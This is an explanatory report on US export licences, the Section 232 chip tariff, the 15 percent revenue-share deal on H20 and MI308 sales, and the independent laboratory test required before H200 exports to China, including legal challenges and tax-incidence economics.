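# Tariffs and Laboratory Testing in the AI Chip Trade

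## How AI chips are made, licensed and taxed

AI chips are processors built for training and running AI models. Nvidia, the US company that leads the field, sells several generations of them, including the H200. Its American rival AMD sells a comparable line that includes the MI325X. Since October 2022, the US government has required anyone selling the most capable of these chips to China to first get an export licence, which is official permission to send a controlled item to a given buyer abroad.

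Since 2025 the government has also attached charges and tests to some of those sales. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in exchange for a 25 percent payment, without specifying 25 percent of what. The administration carried this out a month later through two measures, according to *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), a briefing from the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of Congress. A Commerce Department rule made chips of this class eligible for export licences if an independent US laboratory tests each shipment, and a presidential proclamation put a 25 percent tariff on the same chips when they enter the United States. This import tariff reaches chips bound for China because of where the chips are made.

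### From design to data centre

Nvidia and AMD design their chips in the United States and pay other companies to make them. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Hearing* (2026), a staff memo, describes how contract factories, or foundries, make chips. They coat silicon discs with a light-sensitive material, shine light through a kind of stencil to form the circuit pattern, and then carry out further steps, which can number a thousand or more. The share of the world's chipmaking capacity in US plants fell from 37 percent in 1990 to 10 percent in 2022. The Taiwanese company TSMC has 54 percent of the foundry market for logic chips, the kind that do the calculating. The H200s bound for China are made in Taiwan.

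After fabrication, workers cut the chips from the disc, test them and seal them in packages. An AI chip's package also holds stacks of fast memory, and South Korea makes the largest share of the world's memory, 46 percent. Packaging is even more concentrated in Asia than fabrication. In 2021 the United States had 5 percent of world capacity for assembly, testing and packaging, compared with 38 percent for China and 19 percent for Taiwan. Nearly all American-made chips go to Taiwan for this step, so a processor made in Arizona would usually leave the country and come back as an import.

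Server makers then mount the chips on boards. Nvidia supplies the H200 on boards of four or eight chips. Its partners build these boards into complete machines, often in Taiwan or Mexico, for the companies that run data centres.

A government can collect a duty or hold up a shipment only where goods pass its own customs officers. A server shipped from Taiwan to Texas passes US customs, but one shipped from Taiwan to Shanghai does not. Taiwan can stop the Shanghai shipment on departure, and China can tax or refuse it on arrival. The United States still has legal reach over the companies involved. Its export law covers foreign-made goods that contain more than a minimal share of US content, and the "foreign direct product" rule extends that law to chips that factories abroad make with US technology. The United States can therefore require a licence for the Shanghai sale, but it cannot charge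 a tariff unless the chips enter the country first.

### Export licences

The licensing power comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which directs the president to control "dual-use" items, those with both civilian and military applications. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers these controls. Its Commerce Control List gives each type of controlled item a code, such as 3A090 for the strongest AI chips. The code and the destination together determine whether an exporter needs a licence.

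The chance of getting a licence depends on the review policy. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse unless they see a strong reason to approve. *BIS Opens Door Increasing AI Chip Exports China*, by the law firm Fenwick, describes refusal under this policy as almost certain. Under case-by-case review, officials judge each application on its merits and can still refuse it. BIS also uses a presumption of approval for friendlier destinations.

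US licensing rules can still apply after goods leave the country where they were made. A re-export, which is a shipment of an item under US jurisdiction from one foreign country to another, needs permission just as a direct export does, but the two can face different policies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) moved exports of H200-class chips from the United States to China into case-by-case review. It left re-exports, including shipments straight from a plant abroad, under a presumption of denial. That presumption also still applies to buyers in third countries whose parent companies are headquartered in China.

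The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added AI chips to its export control list on 7 October 2022, in an interim rule that also covered supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. BIS reasoned that AI models trained on such chips could help China design advanced weapons and surveillance systems. One commenter complained that only a small group of specialists could understand the rule. BIS disagreed, but it simplified the chip entry, 3A090, a year later. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) reduced the calculations exporters had to make and extended the licence requirement beyond China and Macau to other countries that raise security, missile or arms-embargo concerns. It also set a presumption of denial for licence applications involving countries under a US arms embargo or companies headquartered there, and a presumption of approval for most others.

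*Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, identifies three aims behind both rules: cutting China off from advanced AI chips, keeping it from buying or building substitutes, and reducing US firms' losses by letting them keep selling weaker chips. The last aim requires officials to define exactly which chips are weak enough to sell.

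### Total processing performance and memory bandwidth

They draw that line mainly with two figures. Total processing performance (TPP) measures how much arithmetic a chip can do. The annex to the White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), better known as Proclamation 11002, gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

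MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Datasheets list this as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. In practice, TPP is the datasheet's speed in trillions of operations per second times the bit length of the numbers being multiplied. The formula includes bit length because chips process short numbers faster than long ones. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers scores 4,800, as does one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers, and that score is enough for the top category of 3A090. If a chip works at several bit lengths, its highest score counts.

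There is one trap. Many AI chips can skip zeros when those fall in a suitable pattern, which doubles the advertised speed, and the formula ignores this "sparse" mode and takes the speed on ordinary, dense data. The H200 datasheet from NVIDIA (2023) lists 3,958 trillion operations a second at 8 bits, with a footnote that says "With sparsity". So:

3,958 ÷ 2 = 1,979 trillion dense operations per second

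1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP

The 16-bit figures give the same answer (1,979 ÷ 2 × 16), while 64-bit arithmetic, at 67 trillion operations a second, gives only 4,288. Anyone who missed the footnote would get 31,664 and wrongly conclude that the H200 was far over the ceiling of 21,000 in the January 2026 licensing rule, when it is well under. NVIDIA also sells a version for air-cooled servers, the H200 NVL. Its listed speed of 3,341 trillion operations a second gives 13,364 TPP, which is below the 14,000 at which the chip tariff's lower band begins. It might still be assessed at the H200's higher figure, because the annex assumes the highest speed that a maker advertises for the integrated circuit, and customs might treat the two versions as one circuit.

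Total DRAM bandwidth is the rate, in gigabytes per second, at which the processor exchanges data with its working memory, including memory inside the same package. It is 4,800 for the H200 and 3,350 for the older H100. The two chips have the same arithmetic speed on their datasheets, so a limit on TPP alone would not distinguish them, but NVIDIA reports that the H200 runs one large language model up to 1.9 times as fast. Bandwidth matters because a chip has to fetch much of the model from memory to produce each new word, and it can spend more time waiting for data than calculating.

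### Section 232 and the assessment of a duty

The chip tariff rests on a different law from the licences. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962* (2026) lays out the procedure. The Commerce Department investigates through BIS, the bureau that also issues export licences, and has 270 days to report. If it finds a threat, the president has 90 days to decide whether to agree and act, and another 15 days to implement any action.

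The law lists factors to weigh, such as the output needed for defence and domestic industry's capacity to supply it, and requires officials to recognise the link between national security and the nation's economic welfare. It does not define national security, which gives a president wide discretion. From 1962 to 1995 the government opened 24 cases and found a threat in eight, seven of them about petroleum. The second Trump administration has opened 13 and announced the outcomes of nine, finding a threat in each.

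Section 232 became more important in February 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law behind most of the 2025 tariffs does not authorise tariffs. The justices contrasted that law with Section 232, which does authorise them.

To assess a duty, customs officers need to know what the goods are, what they are worth and who owes the money. The chip tariff is *ad valorem*, meaning a percentage of customs value. Customs value is normally the price in the sale for export to the United States, excluding international freight and insurance. When goods are sold more than once, the duty depends on which sale is used. Suppose a manufacturer charges Nvidia $7,500 for a finished chip and a customer pays Nvidia $30,000 for it. A 25 percent duty would be $1,875 on the first price and $7,500 on the second. The importer of record, who may be the owner, the buyer or a customs broker,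 files the entry and is liable for the duty.

Two long-standing provisions would normally relieve goods of most or all duty if they only pass through the United States. Drawback usually refunds 99 percent of the duty when the importer re-exports the goods. Proclamation 11002 rules out drawback for the chip tariff; otherwise, the Treasury would have had to refund nearly all the duty it collected on chips that went on to China. The other provision is the foreign-trade zone, a site on US soil that tariff law treats as outside the customs territory. Companies can store goods in a zone and ship them abroad without paying duty. The proclamation requires importers to fix the status of covered chips when they enter a zone, so that the chips cannot later enter the US market at a lower rate. It does not tax goods that leave the zone for another country. However, the January licensing rule requires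 laboratories to do their testing in the customs territory of the United States, which excludes the zones.

### Price, quantity and information

A tariff changes the price of a sale, a cap limits the quantity, and a test lets officials check whether the chips in a shipment match those on the licence. If Chinese demand for AI chips doubled, sales and tariff revenue would grow under a tariff, whereas under a cap the number of chips would stay the same and the price would rise. Testing adds a laboratory fee and some delay but otherwise affects neither price nor quantity. Without some such check, officials have to rely on the exporter's word when they enforce a performance ceiling or a cap.

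Section 232 can be used to control both the price and the quantity of imports. *Current and Forthcoming Section 232 Actions by the Trump Administration* (2026), by the law firm Covington, lists tariffs, quotas, licence fees and tariff-rate quotas, which charge a low rate up to a set volume and a higher one beyond it. An export licence could in principle carry conditions on price, quantity and testing, and the January rule does include a volume cap and a testing requirement. A price condition is legally harder, because the Export Control Reform Act says that "no fee may be charged in connection with" a licence application and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Charging the money as an import tariff keeps it out of the licence itself. The Congressional Research Service says it is debatable whether this satisfies either provision, and no court has yet interpreted the fee ban.

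### Who bears a tariff

The importer of record pays the tariff, but the cost may fall on the seller, if it cuts its price to keep the customer, or on the customer, if it accepts a higher price. Economists call the way this cost is divided the incidence of a tax.

In a competitive market it depends on elasticities. The elasticity of demand is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1 percent, and the elasticity of supply is the percentage by which sellers cut output when the price they receive falls by 1 percent. A small tax opens a gap between what buyers pay and what sellers keep. Buyers retreat from the higher price, sellers from the lower one, and the market settles where the two cutbacks are equal. With both elasticities written as positive numbers, that gives:

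buyer's share = supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

In a hypothetical market, 100,000 chips a year sell at $30,000 each, with a supply elasticity of 3 and a demand elasticity of 1. The government then adds a duty of $600 a chip, or 2 percent. Buyers bear 3 ÷ (3 + 1), or three quarters, of the duty, so they pay $30,450 and sellers keep $29,850. The buyer's price rises by 1.5 percent, which reduces purchases by 1.5 percent, to 98,500 chips a year. The seller's price falls by 0.5 percent, which, at a supply elasticity of 3, reduces supply by the same 1.5 percent.

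A cap of 98,500 chips would have produced the same $30,450 price without a duty. The Treasury collects the $600 gap on each chip under the duty, about $59 million in total, but under a cap that money would go to whoever holds the right to sell.

If sellers cannot change the quantity they supply, supply elasticity is zero and so is the buyer's share of the duty. Buyers already pay as much as they will for the fixed stock of chips, so the duty comes out of the seller's receipts. Foundries need years to add capacity, but a tax on AI chips does not necessarily fall on their makers, because its burden depends on the elasticity of supply to the taxed market. If Nvidia can sell the same chips elsewhere for about the same money, it has no reason to accept less from China, and Chinese buyers have to cover a China-only tax or go without. A binding cap on sales to China, however, fixes the quantity,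 so a tax reduces the extra profit that scarcity had given the seller.

Nvidia is also a large seller with power over its prices. NVIDIA (2026) reported a gross margin of 75 percent for the quarter that ended in January 2026, so direct costs were about a quarter of revenue. Suppose a sole seller makes a chip for $7,500 and earns the most profit by charging $30,000. How much of a 2 percent duty it passes on depends on the shape of the demand curve. If the curve is a straight line, customers become more sensitive to price as it rises, and the seller's most profitable response is to cut its own price by about $515, so the buyer pays only $75 more. If demand has the same elasticity at every price, the seller keeps its price at $30,000 and the buyer pays the full $600 duty. In theory, then, the buyer could pay anything from about an eighth of the duty to all of it.

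Economists have measured how US importers and foreign exporters split the cost of US tariffs in general. Several teams found that nearly all the cost of the 2018–19 tariffs, which were mainly on Chinese goods and on metals, was passed on to US importers. NBER's *The Pass-Through of US Tariffs* (2026) summarises work by Gita Gopinath and Brent Neiman, who put that share at 80 percent. Using US Census Bureau data on 19,000 product categories, they estimate 94 percent for the tariffs of 2025.

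Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and Columbia University reached similar numbers for 2025. In *Who Is Paying for the 2025 U.S. Tariffs?*, Amiti, Flanagan and colleagues (2026) found that US firms and consumers bore nearly 90 percent of the tariff burden in data through November. According to Fortune's *New York Fed Economists Confirm Americans Footing Trump Tariff Bill* (2026), that share fell from 94 percent through August to 86 percent at the end of the period, so foreign exporters bore somewhat more of the burden over time.

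The fullest treatment is *The Anatomy of Tariff Pass-Through into Consumer Prices* by Amiti, Heise and Weinstein (2026). They used about 4.5 million observations of the price per unit, duty included, that importers paid for a given product from a given country, and compared twelve-month price changes with changes in the duty. A simple comparison suggests that 92 percent of a duty is passed through to importers. But importers switch away from heavily taxed goods, which distorts the duty they actually pay. Correcting for this with the official tariff rates lowers the estimate to 86 percent. The estimate for consumer goods is about 90 percent. They also find that a 10 percent tariff on all imports raises the shop prices of consumer goods by about 2.6 percent within a year. This figure does not measure the share of the tariff that consumers pay, because shop prices also cover domestic goods and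 distribution costs.

These are averages over thousands of products, most from industries with far thinner margins than Nvidia's. The longest data series ends in February 2026, about six weeks after the chip tariff began. The averages also describe trade in which a foreign company sells to an American one. When an H200 is bound for China, the seller is American, the final customer is Chinese, and the importer of record may well be acting for the seller. If so, a finding that importers pay nine tenths of a tariff could mean that Nvidia pays that share, unless it can recover the money from its customers in China.

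## The 15 percent revenue share on H20 and MI308 sales

The import tariff was the US government's second attempt to charge for AI chip exports to China. The first came in August 2025, when the government sought 15 percent of the revenue that Nvidia and AMD earned in China from two weaker chips, the H20 and the MI308.

### The April 2025 licence requirement

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay under the export limits that BIS had tightened in October 2023. Mobile World Live cites an estimate that puts its arithmetic speed at 14 percent of the H100's, but the chip was much better at moving data. On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, link speed to other chips, or a combination of the two. The government cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

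Nvidia now held stock built for a market it could no longer supply. It expected to write off up to $5.5 billion, but the charge was $4.5 billion, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2025), because it could reuse some materials. The charge covered excess inventory and purchase commitments. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the requirement took effect, and Computer Weekly reports that it could not ship another $2.5 billion. The following quarter, Nvidia released $180 million of its provisions after finding some buyers outside China.

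New restrictions also stopped AMD's sales of the MI308. AMD (2025) recorded about $800 million in inventory and related charges. Without them, it would have made an operating profit for the quarter instead of an operating loss of $134 million.

### The August agreement

In July, after lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration told both companies they could resume sales. On 10 August, Lowenkron and Sasso (2025) reported for Bloomberg, citing a person familiar with the matter, that Nvidia and AMD had agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their China revenue from the two chips in exchange for export licences. President Trump confirmed the deal the next day. He said of his bargain with Huang, "I want [him] to pay us as a country something."

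Reason's *U.S. Revenue Grab on Chip Exports Raises Legal, Economic Alarms* (2025) quotes the Financial Times, which found no earlier case of a US company agreeing to pay part of its revenue for export licences. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the deal "the model and the beta test" and said he could see it spreading to other industries. According to Tom's Hardware, the White House was still working out how the deal would work and whether it was legal.

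The government never put the 15 percent into a regulation. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors in late August that officials had expressed an "expectation" of receiving the money but had published no rule, as Fortune (2025) reported. Six months later, Nvidia (2026) gave a similar account, but the expected share was now "15% or more". AMD's *Form 10-K/A* (2026) likewise mentions an expectation of 15 percent but no regulation. Without one, no public document set a due date, named the agency that would collect the money or specified what would happen to a company that did not pay.

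### What the companies sold and paid

Nvidia received H20 licences in August 2025 but had shipped nothing under them by the end of that month. By its annual report in February 2026, it had earned about $60 million from them, a little over 1 percent of what it had earned from the H20 in the weeks before the April requirement. Sales were low partly because China's government publicly questioned whether the H20 had built-in vulnerabilities, which, Nvidia says, discouraged customers from buying it. From February to April 2026, the company shipped no data-centre chips of the H20's generation to China.

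AMD sold more, reporting about $390 million of MI308 revenue from China in the last quarter of 2025. It also reversed $360 million of its earlier charge, which left a net cost of about $440 million for the year. But AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said that the shipments filled orders from earlier in 2025, and Sun (2026) quotes her as saying that it was "prudent not to forecast" more.

At 15 percent, the government's share would have been $9 million from Nvidia and $58.5 million from AMD. If Nvidia had kept selling $4.6 billion of H20s a quarter, the government would have received $690 million a quarter from those sales.

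It is unclear whether the government received any of this money. Su said in early December 2025 that AMD was prepared to pay if it shipped the chips, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AMD chief says company ready to pay 15 per cent tax* (2025). AMD's annual report, published after shipments began, still describes the 15 percent as something officials expected. Neither company mentions a payment in its account of the licences.

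### The Constitution's ban on export taxes

The Export Clause of the Constitution forbids any "Tax or Duty" on goods "exported from any State". In two decisions in the 1990s, the Supreme Court applied it strictly.

*United States v. IBM* (1996) concerned a federal tax on premiums paid to foreign insurers. IBM had paid the tax on insurance for products it shipped abroad and sought a refund. The government argued that the Export Clause should allow the tax because it did not single out exports. The Court followed a 1915 decision that had treated a tax on insuring export cargo as a tax on the cargo itself, and held that the clause bars even a general tax if it falls on goods in the course of export. Exporters still owe ordinary income tax because it applies to their net income from all sources. The 15 percent share looks harder to defend than the tax in *IBM* because it applied only to revenue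 from exports to one country. Peter Harrell, a former National Security Council official, called it a clearly unconstitutional export tax, according to Future Perfect.

In *United States v. United States Shoe* (1998), an exporter challenged a charge of 0.125 percent on the value of cargo passing through US ports. The money went towards maintaining harbours, and the government defended the charge as a user fee, which the Export Clause allows as payment for a service. The Court struck it down for exports because a user fee has to roughly match what the payer uses, and the value of cargo doesn't reliably indicate how much a ship uses a harbour. The charge on a small ship full of electronics may be far higher than on a large ship full of gravel, even though the small ship needs less dredging.

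The revenue share was 120 times the harbour rate and had even less to do with any service. Reviewing a licence application costs BIS no more if the chip's price doubles. The law professor Erik Jensen told Fortune (2025) that he could not see how anyone could call the deal a user fee, and contrasted it with docking fees at a government-run port.

This objection is weakest on geography, because the clause protects goods exported "from any State" and the H20 ships from Taiwan. In both *IBM* and *United States Shoe*, the goods left from the United States. Dong (2026) argues against the deal at length in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, but concedes that some cases confine the clause to goods leaving US soil and that the Supreme Court has not squarely ruled on the point. A court that took the narrow view would reject the Export Clause claim without deciding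 whether the 15 percent was a tax.

### The ban on licence fees

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids any fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a licence application, regardless of where the chips are shipped from. Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported that several former officials pointed to this provision within days of the announcement. On a plain reading, it covers the deal, because the companies were to pay a share of the sales that the licences authorised.

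A BIS official told the same publication that the licences do not list the payment as a condition, so the government could argue that BIS judged the applications on their merits, separately from the payment. This is hard to believe because Trump himself said that he wanted the payment in return for allowing the sales. The phrase "in connection with" is also broader than "as a condition of".

The 2018 act also shields most BIS decisions from the usual court review of agency action. Dong argues that a court could still hear this claim, because judges can intervene when an agency breaks a specific and mandatory prohibition in its own statute. The government would probably ask the court to defer to it on national security. Dong replies that the plaintiffs would challenge only the charge, not BIS's technical judgment of which chips are safe to sell.

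Dong also objects that only Congress can levy taxes. In *National Cable Television Association v. United States* (1974), the Supreme Court distinguished fees that recover the cost of a service from charges that raise general revenue, and read the statute at issue as letting agencies collect only the fees. If the 15 percent share is a charge that raises general revenue, the president needed a law to authorise it, and he cited none. Like the fee ban, this argument applies to chips shipped from Taiwan.

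### Whether the payment was voluntary

The best reply to all these objections is that nobody forced the companies to pay. A tax is compulsory, but no statute or regulation required this payment, the licences did not mention it, and two large companies with good lawyers agreed to it. BIS could have refused the licences, and Nvidia was better off with 85 percent of its China revenue than with none. Reason's *Trump Administration Plans To Tax More American Companies on Overseas Sales* (2025) criticises the deal but says it "may pass legal muster".

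But every applicant who pays for a licence prefers the licence to the money. If that kind of consent made a fee lawful, the 2018 act would not forbid any fee. The same reasoning would make any export tax lawful, since an exporter can always avoid the tax by not exporting.

The Supreme Court has also rejected a similar defence in property law. In *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013), it held that the Constitution limits the money a government can demand for a land-use permit, even if the government could have refused the permit outright. The power to refuse permission therefore does not automatically include the power to set a price for it, though a court might not extend that reasoning to export licences, which nobody has a right to.

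Nvidia described the 15 percent share as a business risk rather than a gift. In August 2025 it warned investors that any request for a share of its revenue could expose it to lawsuits, raise its costs and help competitors that had no such arrangement. Nvidia would also need more licences from the same administration, so it had a strong reason to pay whether or not a rule required it.

The reply would be much stronger if AMD and Nvidia shipped their chips, paid nothing and kept their licences, because that would suggest they were free to refuse. It would also mean that the government had charged no fee, leaving little to argue about in court.

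### Who could have sued

A plaintiff in federal court needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the challenged act caused and that a ruling would remedy. Nvidia and AMD had the most direct injury if they paid, but they also had the least reason to sue, because a government that lost its payment could respond by refusing the licences. The Congressional Research Service makes this point about the later 25 percent arrangement.

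Dong lists many other possible plaintiffs, most of them harmed by the sales themselves. Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei and Cambricon face a stronger competitor at home. American cloud companies that rent computing power to Chinese customers could lose business, and US buyers might wait longer for chips or pay more for them. American AI developers could argue that the sales give their Chinese rivals more compute. All of them would have to show that Trump would not have allowed the sales without the money, which his remarks support. The remedy would be a harder problem, because if a court struck down the 15 percent and the administration let the sales continue without the payment, these plaintiffs would be no better off.

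Plaintiffs harmed by the charge itself do not have that problem. Chinese buyers would qualify if Nvidia raised its prices to cover the payment, though Dong thinks they are very unlikely to sue. A US state might also qualify, because a payment that Nvidia cannot pass on lowers Nvidia's taxable profit. States generally tax a share of a company's profit equal to their share of its sales. A state with an 8 percent tax rate and a tenth of Nvidia's sales would therefore lose $9 million × 0.08 × 0.10, or $72,000, from a $9 million payment. That is a trivial sum for a state, but the Supreme Court has accepted a direct loss of specific tax revenue as grounds for standing.

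A Cato Institute commentary described the deal as probably unconstitutional but unlikely to be challenged in court soon. In January 2026, two Nvidia shareholders sued the company in Delaware over the 25 percent arrangement, citing the fee ban. They asked to see company records and did not sue the government or ask the court to stop the payments.

### The policy dispute

Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat, said that the deal put a price on US security concerns and signaled to China and US allies that American principles were "negotiable for the right fee". The Progressive Policy Institute worried that officials who stand to bring in money from a sale would find it harder to judge its risks impartially. It took no position on whether the H20 was safe to sell, which it thought depended on hard technical questions, such as whether the controls had slowed China's chip industry or pushed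 Huawei to improve.

Defenders said the chips were weak enough to sell. Trump called the H20 "obsolete". The Biden administration had also been willing to allow such sales. Its commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, said in 2023 that Nvidia "can, will and should sell AI chips" to China, as long as it did not sell its best ones. Defenders also argued that if the sales were going ahead anyway, the public might as well share in the profit.

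The H20's weakness is a reason to allow its sale, but it does not explain the charge. If the chip posed no danger, the government had no security reason to require a licence, and so nothing to bargain with. A payment to the Treasury would not reduce any danger the chip did pose, such as its use in Chinese supercomputers.

A more careful defence of the revenue share is that a licence to sell in a restricted market is valuable because the government restricts the market, so the public has some claim to part of that value. The government already auctions radio frequencies on similar reasoning. But Congress authorised those auctions, while it banned fees for export licences.

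### The December 2025 announcement

In December 2025 Trump extended the approach to a much stronger chip, the H200. He wrote on social media that Nvidia could sell it to Chinese buyers that had US approval. In return, "25% will be paid to the United States of America", according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced* (2026). The same approach would apply to AMD, Intel and other companies. The H200 does arithmetic as fast as the H100, or about seven times as fast as the H20 on the estimate above, so the sale was harder to defend by calling the chip obsolete.

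The White House also changed how it would collect the money, taking it as an import tariff when the chips came to the United States for testing. This gave the charge a statutory basis and let the customs service collect it. Because the chips would then ship to China from the United States, Dong thinks the Export Clause objection is stronger than it was for the H20.

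## The laboratory test required before export to China

H200s bound for China have to pass through the United States because of a rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security issued on 13 January 2026. The rule took effect two days later, without a period for public comment. It moves certain AI chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review if the exporter meets nine conditions, including that an independent laboratory in the United States tests every shipment.

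### Which chips and buyers qualify

A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total DRAM bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 has a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second, each about a quarter below the limit. BIS names AMD's MI325X as another chip that qualifies.

According to the rule's summary, the chip must also have already been on sale in the United States when the rule came out. The amended regulations do not include this condition, so it is unclear whether a maker could design a new chip to fit under the ceilings, as Nvidia did with the H20 under earlier limits. The maker would at least have to sell the new chip to American customers first, because the volume cap ties exports to US sales.

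The easier policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau, so a Chinese company can get case-by-case review for a data centre in Shanghai but not for one in Singapore. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that transfers within China still face a presumption of denial, so a Chinese buyer would probably not get permission to resell its H200s to another company there.

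### The nine conditions

The applicant has to certify that it meets the following conditions, or commit to certifying this before export:

1. It has told BIS how many of the chips it has shipped to US customers. It has also given BIS the chip's specifications and explained any changes since launch.
2. The exports will not delay US orders or divert foundry capacity from chips for US users.
3. The total TPP exported to China and Macau is no more than half the total shipped to US customers.
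4. The chips are not for military or weapons use, and no blacklisted party is involved or will get remote access.
5. The recipient has described how it screens its own customers.
6. BIS has a list of intended remote users from eight destinations, including China and Russia.
7. A recipient that rents out computing power will not give undisclosed users the weights of models trained on the chips (the learned numbers that make up a model) without BIS's permission. It will also keep barred parties from using algorithms trained on them.
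8. The applicant has described the physical security at the recipient's site.
9. A qualified independent laboratory will review every shipment before it leaves the United States.

Only the last condition requires an outside examiner. For the others, BIS relies on what the exporter and its customer report, though it says it will routinely check the relevant parts. Several conditions are risky to certify because they concern the future conduct of companies in China that the exporter does not control. In *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, the law firm ArentFox Schiff expects licences to go to "exporters with the courage and wherewithal to apply".

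### How the test works

The exporter chooses a laboratory and gives BIS the laboratory's name and US address. It can do this even after BIS has approved the licence, as long as the chips have not yet left.

The laboratory then picks its sample. BIS requires a review of every shipment but not of every chip, and the rule sets no sample size.

Next, the laboratory confirms that four figures for the sample are at or below those in the licence application: TPP, total DRAM bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and copackaged DRAM capacity. Interconnect bandwidth is the rate at which the chip exchanges data with devices outside its package, counting both directions. It matters because training a large model takes many chips working together. Copackaged DRAM capacity is the amount of memory inside the package. Applicants must also declare the chip's peak power use, but the rule does not list it among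 the figures for the laboratory to confirm.

If the chips pass, the laboratory certifies this to the exporter, who files the certificate with BIS before shipping. The rule does not require the exporter to wait for BIS to respond.

A qualified laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States. It cannot be controlled by a company that is based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo. It cannot hold a financial stake in the exporter, the recipient or any other party to the sale, or gain anything from the export beyond its testing fee. It also needs the expertise to check the figures, but the rule creates no system to accredit laboratories or approve them in advance.

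These rules leave one conflict of interest, because the exporter chooses and pays the laboratory. A laboratory that wants repeat business has a reason to please its client, much as a financial auditor does. The main safeguard is that BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, for example by writing to an exporter or posting a notice on its website. Every exporter using that laboratory then loses access to case-by-case review until it tells BIS that it has chosen a qualified replacement. This gives exporters a reason to avoid laboratories with poor reputations, but even a careful exporter could lose its place in the queue through a decision BIS need not explain.

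### Laboratories, fees and delays

The rule does not specify a laboratory, fee or deadline, or require anyone to publish the certificates. The laboratories' names, fees and turnaround times do not appear to be public. Nvidia (2026) lists testing, tariffs and shipping among many items in its cost of revenue, so a laboratory's fee would be hard to identify in the company's accounts.

The laboratories had little to test in the rule's first six months. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department under secretary who heads BIS, told a House committee on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

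Suppose an exporter sends 5,000 chips worth $30,000 each, or $150 million in total. A laboratory fee of $100,000 would add $20 a chip. If testing delayed the shipment by two weeks, financing the stock at 8 percent a year would cost about $460,000, or $92 a chip. A 25 percent duty would be $7,500 a chip. Even if the real fee were ten times higher, the test would cost far less than the tariff.

Delays could grow if sales increase, because laboratories need servers that can power and cool the H200's multi-chip boards, and most independent laboratories may have few of them.

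BIS published an estimate of the rule's burden, but it covers paperwork only. BIS expected 100 more licence applications a year, because exporters are more likely to apply when they have a real chance of approval. It expected these to add 28.3 hours of work, or 17 minutes per application. But BIS puts the time needed to fill in the form at 29.7 minutes, which would make 49.5 hours for 100 applications, and it does not explain the difference in the rule. BIS expected reporting the test results to add a "minimal" amount to the burden. It gave no estimate for the testing itself or for the detour through the United States.

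### What the test can detect

The test can detect a chip that is more powerful than its licence states. For example, a maker could fit more or faster memory without changing the chip's name. The test could also detect chips from Nvidia's newer and more powerful Blackwell generation in a shipment declared as H200s.

How well it does this depends on the sample. If a share *s* of a large shipment is too strong and the laboratory tests *n* chips at random, the chance of finding at least one is:

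1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*

If every chip exceeds its stated performance, testing one is enough to detect it. If only one chip in 100 does, a sample of 100 has a 63 percent chance of including one, and a sample of about 300 has a 95 percent chance. The test is therefore good at catching a model that breaks its limits, but likely to miss a few stronger chips hidden among thousands of ordinary ones. The buyer would also gain less from a few such chips than from a full shipment of them.

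TPP is hard to measure because it is a theoretical peak, and real programs run below it. A chip that runs faster than the licensed figure has clearly failed, but a slower result doesn't prove that the chip's peak is low enough, so the laboratory would also need to know how many arithmetic units the chip has and how fast they can run. If a maker slowed a chip through its firmware, a speed test would measure the reduced speed, and a buyer who later removed the limit would have a more powerful chip than the certificate describes. The rule lets the laboratory choose its method.

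### Why BIS requires the test

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argues in the rule that laboratories without ties to manufacturers or suppliers produce unbiased and credible results. It also says that the conditions as a whole make it clearer what companies are exporting. A BIS press release says that the test verifies the product's "performance and security", but the rule requires the laboratory to confirm only the chip's technical capabilities and functions, not to look for security flaws or signs of tampering. In the same release, Kessler said that selling the H200 to China under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", which is a reason to allow the sales but doesn't explain why the chips need testing.

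One objection to the test is that nobody doubted the H200's specifications. Nvidia had published them in 2023, and US data centres had used the chip long enough to start retiring it. Reuters' *US approves Nvidia H200 chip exports to China with some conditions* (2026) reports critics' warnings that the sales could strengthen China's military AI. Those critics thought the H200 was too powerful to sell even if it performed as advertised, so a laboratory certificate would not address their concern.

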